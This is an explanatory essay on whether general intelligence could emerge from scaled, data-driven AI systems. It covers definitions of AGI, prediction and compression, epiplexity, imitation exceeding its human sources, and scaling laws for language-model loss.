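# Could general intelligence emerge from scaled, data-driven AI systems, and how would early abstraction show?

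## What does it mean for general intelligence to emerge from data?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that can do, or learn to do, a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, arrived at it independently in 2001.

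For decades, the obvious way to build a generally intelligent machine was to write down the knowledge it needed. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The rules left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, recounts this episode as background to the approach that replaced it. The most capable systems of 2026 are data-driven, meaning their abilities come from training on data or experience rather than from hand-written rules. They have improved as the data, the models and the computation behind them grew. Could continuing this process produce general intelligence, and what would the early signs look like?

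Part of the disagreement about general intelligence is over what the term means. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that when a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model in 2023, people largely agreed on what the model had done but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence. The terms therefore need careful definition, starting with "training".

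### Training by prediction

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers. Its inputs are also numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes that stand for words, and they pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on the total, usually after a simple change such as replacing negative totals with zero. The weights and a few similar numbers are the network's parameters. When the parameters are random, the output is noise, and training is the search for better values.

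A language model learns from text split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is" and continues with "Paris". If the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.05, its loss on that token is −ln(0.05), about 3.0. If it gave 0.5, the loss would be about 0.7. Training tries to lower the average loss, which means giving higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would reduce the loss. It moves all the parameters a little that way and repeats the process with more text. To write, the trained model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

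This recipe includes nothing specific to geography or reasoning, but Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that internet text covers almost every domain and records the outputs of human thinking, such as political argument, worked mathematics and recalled history. A model that predicts this text better is modelling those outputs better. Whether that requires anything like the thinking behind them is disputed.

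The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, dates from 2017, when its inventors proposed it for machine translation. It also suited parallel training on large amounts of hardware, which let developers build very large networks. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion. Developers call the first and largest stage of a model's training "pretraining" and any later training "post-training."

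### Training by reward

Learning by prediction requires a right answer to compare with, and many tasks don't provide one. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, sometimes receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that were rewarded. Legg and Hutter illustrate this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up 81% of the time, so two is the better guess. The player isn't told which coins are in use, but will find out by trying different guesses and keeping count of what each has won.

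Real tasks are harder, mostly because the reward comes long after the actions that earned it. Still, DeepMind's AlphaZero used this method in 2017 to beat specialised programs at several board games, with one algorithm and no examples of human play.

Language models now get both kinds of training. At first the reward came from people who marked the answers they preferred. Transformer reports that developers increasingly give models tasks with checkable answers, such as code or mathematical proofs, and an automatic checker gives the reward. Much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use comes from this method, though most of the models' knowledge still comes from pretraining. These models also use test-time computation, which is work done on a problem after training, often as long written reasoning before the answer.

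### Three definitions of general intelligence

Suppose one of these systems did become generally intelligent. What would have become true of it? Researchers have given at least three serious answers.

Legg and Hutter went through the definitions that psychologists had offered and kept what recurred: someone with a goal, acting in surroundings that are not fully known. Intelligence, they concluded, is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then made each part of the phrase exact. An agent, π, is anything that takes the history so far and chooses an action. An environment, μ, takes the history and returns an observation and a reward, with the total reward never exceeding 1. The expected total for that agent in that environment is V. The agent's universal intelligence is

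$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The formula adds up the total reward the agent can expect in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate (the set E), after halving each reward once for every bit in the shortest program that describes the environment. The length of that program, K(μ), is known as Kolmogorov complexity. An environment with a 10-bit shortest description has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth.

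Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because an infinite collection cannot be weighted equally, and because Occam's razor advises preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. For example, almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be scored as wrong on an intelligence test.

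The formula ranks some familiar machines sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other. A simple learner that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it picks up at least some regularity in almost every environment.

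The objections are mathematical as well as philosophical. No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K, so nobody can calculate the score. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they are offering a definition, not a practical test. A worse problem is that K depends on the programming language. This hardly matters for Kolmogorov complexity by itself, because switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits. But the weights in the score depend exponentially on K, so a shift of 20 bits changes a weight about a millionfold. For this reason Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, called the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, "entirely subjective". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while the score depends almost completely on those at or below 100.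 *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that performance is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can raise it by adding data without making the system more general. His example is a hashtable, a lookup table that responds to each new situation with the action stored for the most similar old one. With enough stored situations it would play any video game well, but it would never get better at handling anything really new. OpenAI Five practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players, but within days of the public being allowed to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win.

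Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. He measures how much skill a system gains across a range of tasks, relative to what its designers built in and how much experience it used, and gives more credit for tasks further from anything it has met. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. He also rejects a universal scale, because human minds are specialised too. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of towns but very poor at finding the longest one. He thinks human tasks are the only yardstick available for now. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the latest in a series of puzzle tests that he began, accordingly describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

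In Chollet's formalism, the "intelligent system" is whatever produces the skill. For a network trained on one game, that is the training procedure, and the finished network is only a "skill program", the procedure's fixed output. The distinction is less clear for language models, since a finished model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Efficiency also may not be all that people mean by "intelligence". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to efficiency, though it accepts efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. Legg and Hutter had earlier raised the same difficulty by asking whether a young child, who learns fast but can do little, is as intelligent as an adult.

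The remaining approach is to list what human minds can do and check whether an AI can do each thing on the list. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

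| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
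| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These figures date from October 2025 and are no guide to current models. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two systems in August 2026. The pattern is still informative, with scores near the maximum in mathematics and reading and zero for storing new experiences.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, but a plain average lets a high score in mathematics make up for missing memory. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, would give GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero. The paper averages over a range of stricter and looser means, which gives GPT-5 about 24%.

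Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, would report a profile of a system's abilities instead of a single number. The profile would cover ten faculties of their own choosing, among them attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). For each faculty, it would show the share of people the system outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They think earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human cognition and lack robust human comparisons. They published their own framework in March 2026 with profiles of hypothetical systems only, because good tests for several of the faculties did not yet exist.

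Aguilera Briones notes that recent definitions of AGI measure different things, rather than being competing estimates of one quantity. A hypothetical product shows how much their results can differ. A company buys practice material for every kind of item in the ten-ability battery, millions of examples of each, and trains a system until it performs like a well-educated adult on all of them. It then adds a short routine that, in any task with buttons to press and rewards to collect, keeps a table of which presses produced rewards. The system scores close to 100% on breadth. The one item that requires working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback counts for only 1% of the total.

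If the system needs 200,000 hands of a new card game to reach the level a person reaches in twenty, it is barely intelligent by Chollet's definition, and its other skills came from training the company paid for. Legg and Hutter's formula would give a different result. Nobody could compute the score, but the little routine would put the system well above Deep Blue because the formula gives so much weight to simple environments. Most of the expensive training would barely affect the score. Anyone who says a system is or isn't generally intelligent is using one of these definitions, whether or not they mention it.

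### Emergence and sudden emergence

Emergence here means that a model gains an ability nobody trained it for directly. GPT-2 is the standard early case. It was trained only to predict internet text, yet Kearns recounts that larger versions got better at summarising, translating and answering questions. The definition says "directly" because the internet contains translations and summaries, so the model had seen examples of these tasks even though nobody had set it to do them. Once developers reward a model for correct proofs, skill at similar proofs no longer counts as emergent, though skill that carries over to different tasks still would.

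Many writers also use "emergence" for an ability that appears abruptly, absent in small and somewhat larger models but present past a certain size. Sudden emergence is a separate claim, because an ability can emerge without anyone training for it and still improve smoothly with scale. Researchers disagree about which abilities appear suddenly, partly because, as Kearns notes, different ways of scoring the same benchmark can give conflicting answers. General intelligence could emerge from data without any sudden step, and a sudden step in one narrow skill would be little evidence of generality.

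### The strong and the broad scaling claim

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is a well-known argument for the belief that size might be enough. It reviews seventy years of AI research and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their knowledge of the problem into their systems, which helped for a while, but a general method that used far more computation later overtook those systems and showed that the built-in knowledge was unnecessary. Sutton singles out two general methods, search and learning, which keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

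The essay appeared in March 2019, shortly after GPT-2, and the next few years seemed to support its argument. Developers kept the design much the same, enlarged the model, the data and the computation, and found that loss fell along a predictable curve. This led to the strong scaling claim that enlarging all three in pretraining is enough to reach general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation regards pretraining scaling as the dominant approach to AGI from 2019 to 2024, followed by a second kind of scaling, reasoning at test time.

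The broad scaling claim is weaker than the strong one. It holds that general learning methods at large scale, including reinforcement learning and test-time computation, are enough without any new principle. Sutton's essay supports this version much better than the strong one. He never mentions language models, and he ends by calling for agents "that can discover like we can" rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. A network trained on the written record of human discovery is an odd fit for that goal.

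Much public argument conflates the two claims. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that scaling language models alone will not lead to human-level AI, and many people who accept the broad claim would agree. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, has raised over a billion dollars on the bet that systems can reach superintelligence by learning from their own experience, without human text. His position rejects the strong claim and is close to a pure form of the broad one. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%, so he gives even the broad claim roughly even odds. Transformer reports all three positions.

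The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. A success by a model that went through heavy reinforcement learning and reasons at length before answering is relevant to the broad claim, but it is very weak evidence about pretraining alone. The boundary of the broad claim is not sharp, since nobody has settled when a new network design counts as a new principle rather than an improvement.

### Abstraction: the table and the rule

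All three definitions favour systems that can handle new cases. There are two very different ways to get a set of answers right, and one is to store them. For example, there are 900 three-digit numbers, from 100 to 999, and so 900 × 900 = 810,000 sums of two of them. A machine could store the answer to every one and look up 834 when asked for 478 + 356.

A schoolchild adds the numbers in columns. Eight and six make 14, so the child writes 4 and carries 1. Seven, five and the carried 1 make 13, so the child writes 3 and carries 1. Four, three and the carried 1 make 8, which again gives 834. This method needs the sums of 100 pairs of digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and a rule for carrying. The child and the table both get every three-digit sum right, so we couldn't tell them apart by testing only such sums.

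The table has no entry for 4,782 + 3,569. Extending it to all pairs of four-digit numbers would take another 81 million entries, and each further digit would multiply that number by a hundred. The column method gives the answer, 8,351, without being extended. The method is an abstraction, meaning a representation or rule that keeps what many cases share, drops their surface details, and works on new cases. It keeps the way digits combine and carry, and drops the particular numbers and their lengths.

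A third possibility, between the table and the rule, causes most of the problems in practice. Suppose a pupil adds each column and never carries. This gives the right answer whenever the units add up to 9 or less and the tens do too. Each column meets that condition in 55 of 100 cases, so the method works for about 30% of all three-digit sums. If the pupil's worksheets contained only those sums, the pupil would get perfect marks. Such a procedure is called a shortcut because it gives right answers on familiar data without capturing the intended rule. It would also give the right answer to some four-digit sums, so the test has to include sums that need carrying as well as longer ones. Researchers call a test that differs from the practice material in this way out-of-distribution.

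A pocket calculator carries digits correctly, but nobody thinks it is intelligent, because an engineer built in the rule. Chollet makes the same point about any program that records a person's solution, because the intelligence was in working that solution out. It would be remarkable if a data-driven system learned such rules from examples alone, in one domain after another. Even for addition, what a network learns may be neither the general rule nor a table of memorized answers. For example, it could get nearly every four-digit sum right and fail only where a carry runs through several columns.

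## Why might learning to predict lead to general intelligence?

Pretraining optimizes a model only to predict the next token. The case for expecting general intelligence from this has four premises: text records the results of human thinking; predicting text well requires a model of whatever produced it; a network's limited capacity favours compact, general mechanisms over stored cases; and training finds such mechanisms. If all of this is true, a good enough predictor of text would have to contain much of what people use to write it. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay the pseudonymous writer Gwern wrote after the release of GPT-3, sets out a detailed version of the argument. Gwern calls the argument "logically impeccable" but unconvincing.

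### Loss and compression

Suppose "rain" follows certain words half the time, "snow" a quarter of the time and "sun" a quarter. With base-2 logarithms, which give the loss in bits, a model with exactly the right probabilities has a loss of 1 bit on "rain" and 2 bits on "snow" or "sun", an average of 1.5 bits. A model that gives "sun" a probability of one half and the other two words a quarter each has an average loss of 1.75 bits.

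The average loss, or cross-entropy, always splits into two parts:

$$H(P,Q) = H(P) + D(P\,\|\,Q)$$

P stands for the source's probabilities and Q for the model's. The entropy, H(P), is the source's unpredictability, which is 1.5 bits in the example, and no model can remove it. The divergence, D, is the extra loss that results when the model's probabilities differ from the source's, which is 0.25 bits for the second model. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Training can reduce only the divergence, so a falling loss means the model is getting closer to the source.

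Any predictor can also serve as a compressor. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, gives likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones, so a token with probability q takes up about −log₂ q bits. A receiver with the same model can decode the result. The total loss on a text is therefore almost exactly the size of the compressed file, and the file shrinks only when the model has learned some regularity in the text.

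### Does text record thinking?

People's writing depends on logic, cause and effect, and the fact that objects stay where they are put. Gwern argues that a model has to learn all this to predict the writing well. But most text is a finished product that omits much of the work behind it. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts, and the doctors whom researchers questioned in the 1970s couldn't put everything they knew into words. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, adds that people may spend hours on a passage that a model has to predict with a fixed number of steps per token.

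Text may also not be enough to determine what produced it. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) points out that many hypotheses about the writers' minds fit the same documents, especially when the documents have many authors and contain a lot of noise. Scientists run experiments to separate such hypotheses, but a model that only reads can't, so even a perfect reasoner would remain unsure. This is a good objection to the idea that a text predictor must end up with an accurate copy of human psychology. It is a weaker objection to the argument about general intelligence, which requires mechanisms that work on many problems but not that people use the same ones.

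### The detective story

Gwern thinks the last bits of a language model's loss are the ones that require reasoning to remove. In Gwern's account, random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers this to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. Once the model has learned which words go together, the loss is below 3, and at about 2 its sentences begin to make sense. Gwern puts people at roughly 0.7. Near that level, the gains are tiny. A model that always uses "she" for Janelle, rather than guessing between "he" and "she", lowers its loss on that sentence by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering that a character died ten sentences ago lowers the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

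Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used a murder mystery to illustrate how learning to predict can reward understanding. If a 100,000-token novel has eight suspects and the model considers them equally likely, its loss when the detective names the culprit is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. A model that had worked out the answer from the clues would lose almost nothing. Better knowledge of spelling or style can't reduce this loss, because all eight names are equally good English at that point, so the model has to use the evidence. A general skill at weighing evidence would also reduce its loss on court reports, medical case histories and discussions of broken software.

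Averaged over the whole novel, though, 3 bits come to 0.00003 bits per token. If the novel has 5,000 commas and a model improves its prediction of each by 0.01 bits, it saves 50 bits, more than sixteen times as much. Two models could therefore have almost the same average loss even if only one can solve murders. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) provides evidence that the average hides useful information, because its method forecast models' performance on tasks better than methods that use only the average loss. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* notes that the last few tokens a model gets wrong can decide whether it solves a hard problem.

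However, training responds to the loss at individual tokens, not only to the average. At the token where the name appears, the loss is 3 bits, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce it. But such tokens are rare, and deduction is seldom the easiest way to predict them. A model might learn that the obvious suspect in this genre is usually innocent. If that raises the culprit's probability to a quarter, it saves 1 of the 3 bits without using the clues. The model could save all 3 by recalling a review in its training data that gives away the ending. So modeling what produced a text helps to predict it, but a particular fall in loss could have a simpler explanation.

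### Why a short rule can beat storage

A compressed file can't be read without the program that decompresses it, so a fair comparison of two models adds the length of each model to the length of the data after that model compresses it. Under the minimum description length principle, the better model is the one with the smallest total, so a rule is worth including only if it shortens the compressed data by more than it lengthens the model.

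The 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers have answers between 200 and 1,998, so each answer takes up to 11 bits to store and the whole table takes nearly nine million. Suppose a program for adding in columns takes 5,000 bits. If the text contains only a hundred such sums, storing their answers takes less space, at about 1,100 bits. At around 460 sums, the answers and the program take the same space. Beyond that, the program saves more space with each additional sum because its length stays fixed. Gwern expects the same in neural networks. Storing a few sums is easier than learning arithmetic, but the internet contains far too many sums for a network to store.

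The same calculation can favour a shortcut. A pupil who adds each column without carrying follows a shorter rule than one who carries. If sums with carries are rare in the data, the shortest description of the data is the no-carry rule plus a list of exceptions. Favouring short descriptions leads to the intended rule only when the data contain enough cases that the shortcut gets wrong.

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff took the preference for short descriptions to its limit. His ideal predictor combines every source that a computer could simulate, and weights each source ν by the length of its shortest description, K(ν), just as Legg and Hutter later weighted environments. The probability that the predictor assigns to a text x is

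$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Let μ be the true source. It is one of the terms in the sum, and no term is negative, so ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times μ(x). Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu)$$

However long the text is, the predictor's total loss is at most K(μ) bits more than that of someone who knew the true source from the start. If describing the source takes a billion bits, the excess averages at most a thousandth of a bit per token over a trillion tokens. Solomonoff's bound is usually stated in terms of errors. For an endless sequence of bits, the expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities at each step is at most about 0.35 × K(μ). Because this sum is finite, the errors must eventually approach zero.

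No computer can run this predictor exactly, because some programs run forever without producing anything and no general method can identify them all. Solomonoff's guarantee also can't hold for any other predictor that a computer can run. Given such a predictor, we can write a short program that always outputs whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor then loses at least 1 bit at every step, even though the sequence has a short description.

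Real systems can still benefit from looking for short descriptions. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network that searches for the shortest rule behind each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set. The program was given some basic concepts to build with, so the result shows that compression can produce new rules, but not that it can do so without any starting concepts.

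### What a learner with limited time can find

Solomonoff's predictor has unlimited time, and every real learner has a deadline. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, show that the deadline changes what there is to learn. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one with the smallest total of program length and expected loss:

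$$P^{*} = \underset{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}{\arg\min}\left\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

The length of this best program is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". The remaining loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to a learner with that much time. Endless repetition of 01 has little of either. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program only has to assign heads and tails a probability of one half each. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator comes from a short program, but it looks like coin tosses because no learner could work out that program in a reasonable time.

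A learner with limited time can also end up with more structure than the program that generated its data. Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. The entire rule is that a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. With enough time, a learner can predict the grid a thousand steps ahead by applying the rule a thousand times. A learner without time for that can instead learn that some shapes stay still, that others blink, that a five-cell shape called a glider travels diagonally, and what happens when these shapes collide. This catalogue of shapes and collisions is much longer than the rule.

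Finzi and colleagues observed this effect in rule 54, a simpler system than the Game of Life, though they haven't proved that the Game of Life itself meets their formal definition. In rule 54, each cell in a row changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained one kind of transformer to predict a later state of the row directly, and another to write out the states in between. With little computation, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as computation increased. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because that model had learned the short rule and was just applying it. For natural data, they expect more computation to keep revealing more structure, at least for any amount we could realistically have.

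Detective novels have the same asymmetry, since the author can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, while the reader has to work backwards from them. Finzi and colleagues built a small version of this. They generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities and gave a model the table with part of it missing. The generating program only looked up entries in the table, but the model learned both to look up entries and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. Its final loss matched the theoretical value for using both methods.

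Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers have to estimate epiplexity from training runs. The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 4 over the first million tokens and then stays there, the area is 3 million bits. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for trivial data, because it falls at once. A more rigorous method, usually two to ten times slower, trains a second network on text sampled from the first and adds up the divergence between the two during training. The simple estimate tends to be several times larger, but the two methods mostly agree on which datasets have more structure. Web text had more estimated structure than chess games and far more than small images, in which over 99% of the information looked random.

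In one of their chess experiments, the models that predicted their training data less well learned more that they could use elsewhere. They trained models on the same games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final board and the other with the final board followed by the moves. Starting with the board is harder because the model has to infer the game that led to it, and both the loss and the epiplexity were higher. After some further training, the board-first models were clearly better at judging who was ahead in a position and about as good at chess puzzles.

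Finzi and colleagues warn that this won't always happen, because epiplexity measures how much structure a model has extracted, and that structure may be irrelevant to the next task. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that epiplexity is also not yet something to train for directly, since existing estimates don't provide a low-compute signal for adjusting a network's parameters. The idea has still proved useful for thinking about systems that write their own training material. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) uses it to argue that such material must be neither too simple nor too hard for the current model.

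### Can a predictor surpass the people it learned from?

If pretraining teaches a model to match human text, the model seemingly could never be better than the people who wrote it. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* raises this objection. For example, a prompt might announce the solution to an unsolved research problem. Even if the model could work out the solution, the most likely continuation is what people usually write after such an announcement, which isn't a solution. A more accurate predictor would be even more likely to produce the usual text.

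If general intelligence means matching a well-educated adult, the objection wouldn't rule it out, because a perfect imitation of human writers would already be at about that level. But the objection would rule out getting much beyond that level through prediction alone.

Yudkowsky replies that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list of products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. Anyone can write such a list by multiplying, but to predict the primes, a model would have to factor the products, which is extremely hard for large numbers. Scientific papers report measurements that their authors couldn't have foreseen, and predicting someone's mistakes takes more knowledge than making them. So the training objective keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level. Yudkowsky also says that the task is harder than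 being a human, which drew more criticism. One commenter who defended the post conceded that knowing the lowest possible loss does little to predict the loss a given system will reach. Yudkowsky himself doesn't expect language models to factor large numbers.

Experiments have shown how imitators can beat the people they imitate. Suppose that weak chess players find the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise make one of ten different blunders, each 6% of the time. An imitator that copies these frequencies also finds the best move 40% of the time. But if it always plays the move it considers most likely, it finds the best move every time. This is like holding a vote among the players it learned from, in which the most common move wins. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. When the temperature is near zero, the imitator almost always chooses the most likely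 option.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on Lichess chess games, using only players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 or up to 1500. The models were trained on moves and results as text, without the rules or a picture of the board. At a temperature near zero, where a model almost always chooses its most probable move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at a level of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, while players rated 1500 share more of their weaknesses, and choosing the most probable move can't remove a shared mistake. They also proved that, when sources have equal weight in the data, a perfect imitator never beats the best source if it picks moves at the probabilities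 it has learned. They say their result is about removing errors and provides no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways a model can surpass its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. When each expert had only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, a model trained on a hundred of them answered over 80% of questions correctly. Voting fails when experts share a misconception, but a model can still do well if they mostly write about what they know. With enough such experts, the models were almost perfectly accurate even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Large language models presumably owe much of their breadth to this effect.

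The hardest test required combining two facts when no single expert had both. One expert might know who founded a company and another where that founder was born, and the model had to give the birthplace of the company's founder. The models had learned nearly all the individual facts. After 80,000 examples of two-step questions that single experts could answer, a model got 34% of the new combinations right, compared with 20% for a baseline built on simple word statistics. Rephrasing the facts raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. Prediction therefore produced some ability that no single expert had, but much less than the stored facts would have allowed. The study does not cover the discovery of skills that nobody in the data has. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can reward such skills directly, so the imitation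 ceiling counts much more against the strong scaling claim than against the broad one.

### Does training find the mechanisms?

Training may miss a compact mechanism even if one exists. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a task on which interpolation, which means filling in between examples already seen, provably scores 0%. A standard two-layer transformer reached up to 100% on it. This disproves some critics' claim that the transformer design allows only interpolation. But according to the paper, transformers often do interpolate when that works well enough. On web text, it may work well enough most of the time.

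In later work that Sean Goedecke describes on his blog, Gwern argues that today's models generalise worse than people because they haven't "grokked" their main subjects. Grokking is a switch, late in training, from stored answers to a general rule. Researchers have produced it by continuing to train networks long after they had learned all their examples. If Gwern is right, models could learn the general rules behind their main subjects, but ordinary pretraining stops too early.

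Theory hasn't settled whether learning to predict leads to general intelligence. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves necessary and sufficient conditions for "emergent intelligence", but defines it as the existence of a limit that a model's performance approaches as data, model size and training steps grow indefinitely. A model could approach such a limit and still be bad at most things.

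Mathematically, some improvement would lower the loss as long as a model's probabilities differ from those of the source, and many of the improvements left late in training require reasoning about what the text describes. This gives training an incentive to produce reasoning, but it is a conjecture that training will make those improvements with the text and computation people can actually supply. Gwern's essay lists ways it might not. The subtle signals might need more text than exists, the network design might be unable to represent abstractions, or the model might go on absorbing facts and surface detail indefinitely. Past trends in loss don't settle which outcome to expect, since *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that clear scaling laws exist only for loss on a fixed kind of pretraining data. In 2020 Gwern asked what abilities GPT-3 would gain if its loss fell by about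 another 30%, and knew of no one who could answer.

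## Do new abilities appear as systems grow, and can they be foreseen?

Developers can predict how far a larger model's loss will fall much better than they can predict what the model will be able to do. Their predictions of loss come from a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, give its usual form:

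$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L₀ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and training data. The next term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the last is the loss due to limited data. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to existing training runs.

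### Diminishing returns

Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential scaling laws for language models in 2020. They advised anyone with ten times more computation to make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and more than four times the data. Chinchilla took about the same computation to train as Gopher and did better on most tests.

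Hoffmann's team estimated L₀ at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. With those values, the formula gives these losses:

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.91 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.80 |

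Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so each row requires a hundred times as much as the one above it. The loss falls by 0.45, then 0.22, then 0.11, so each hundredfold increase in computation reduces the loss by about half as much as the previous one.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues revised these numbers by recovering Hoffmann's data from a published graph and fitting the formula again. They put the irreducible loss at 1.82 and the exponents at 0.35 and 0.37. By their fit, the largest model in the table would reach a loss of 1.88, and the 1.80 shown there is impossible because it is below the irreducible loss. The trend among models already trained is much more certain than the loss at which it will level off.

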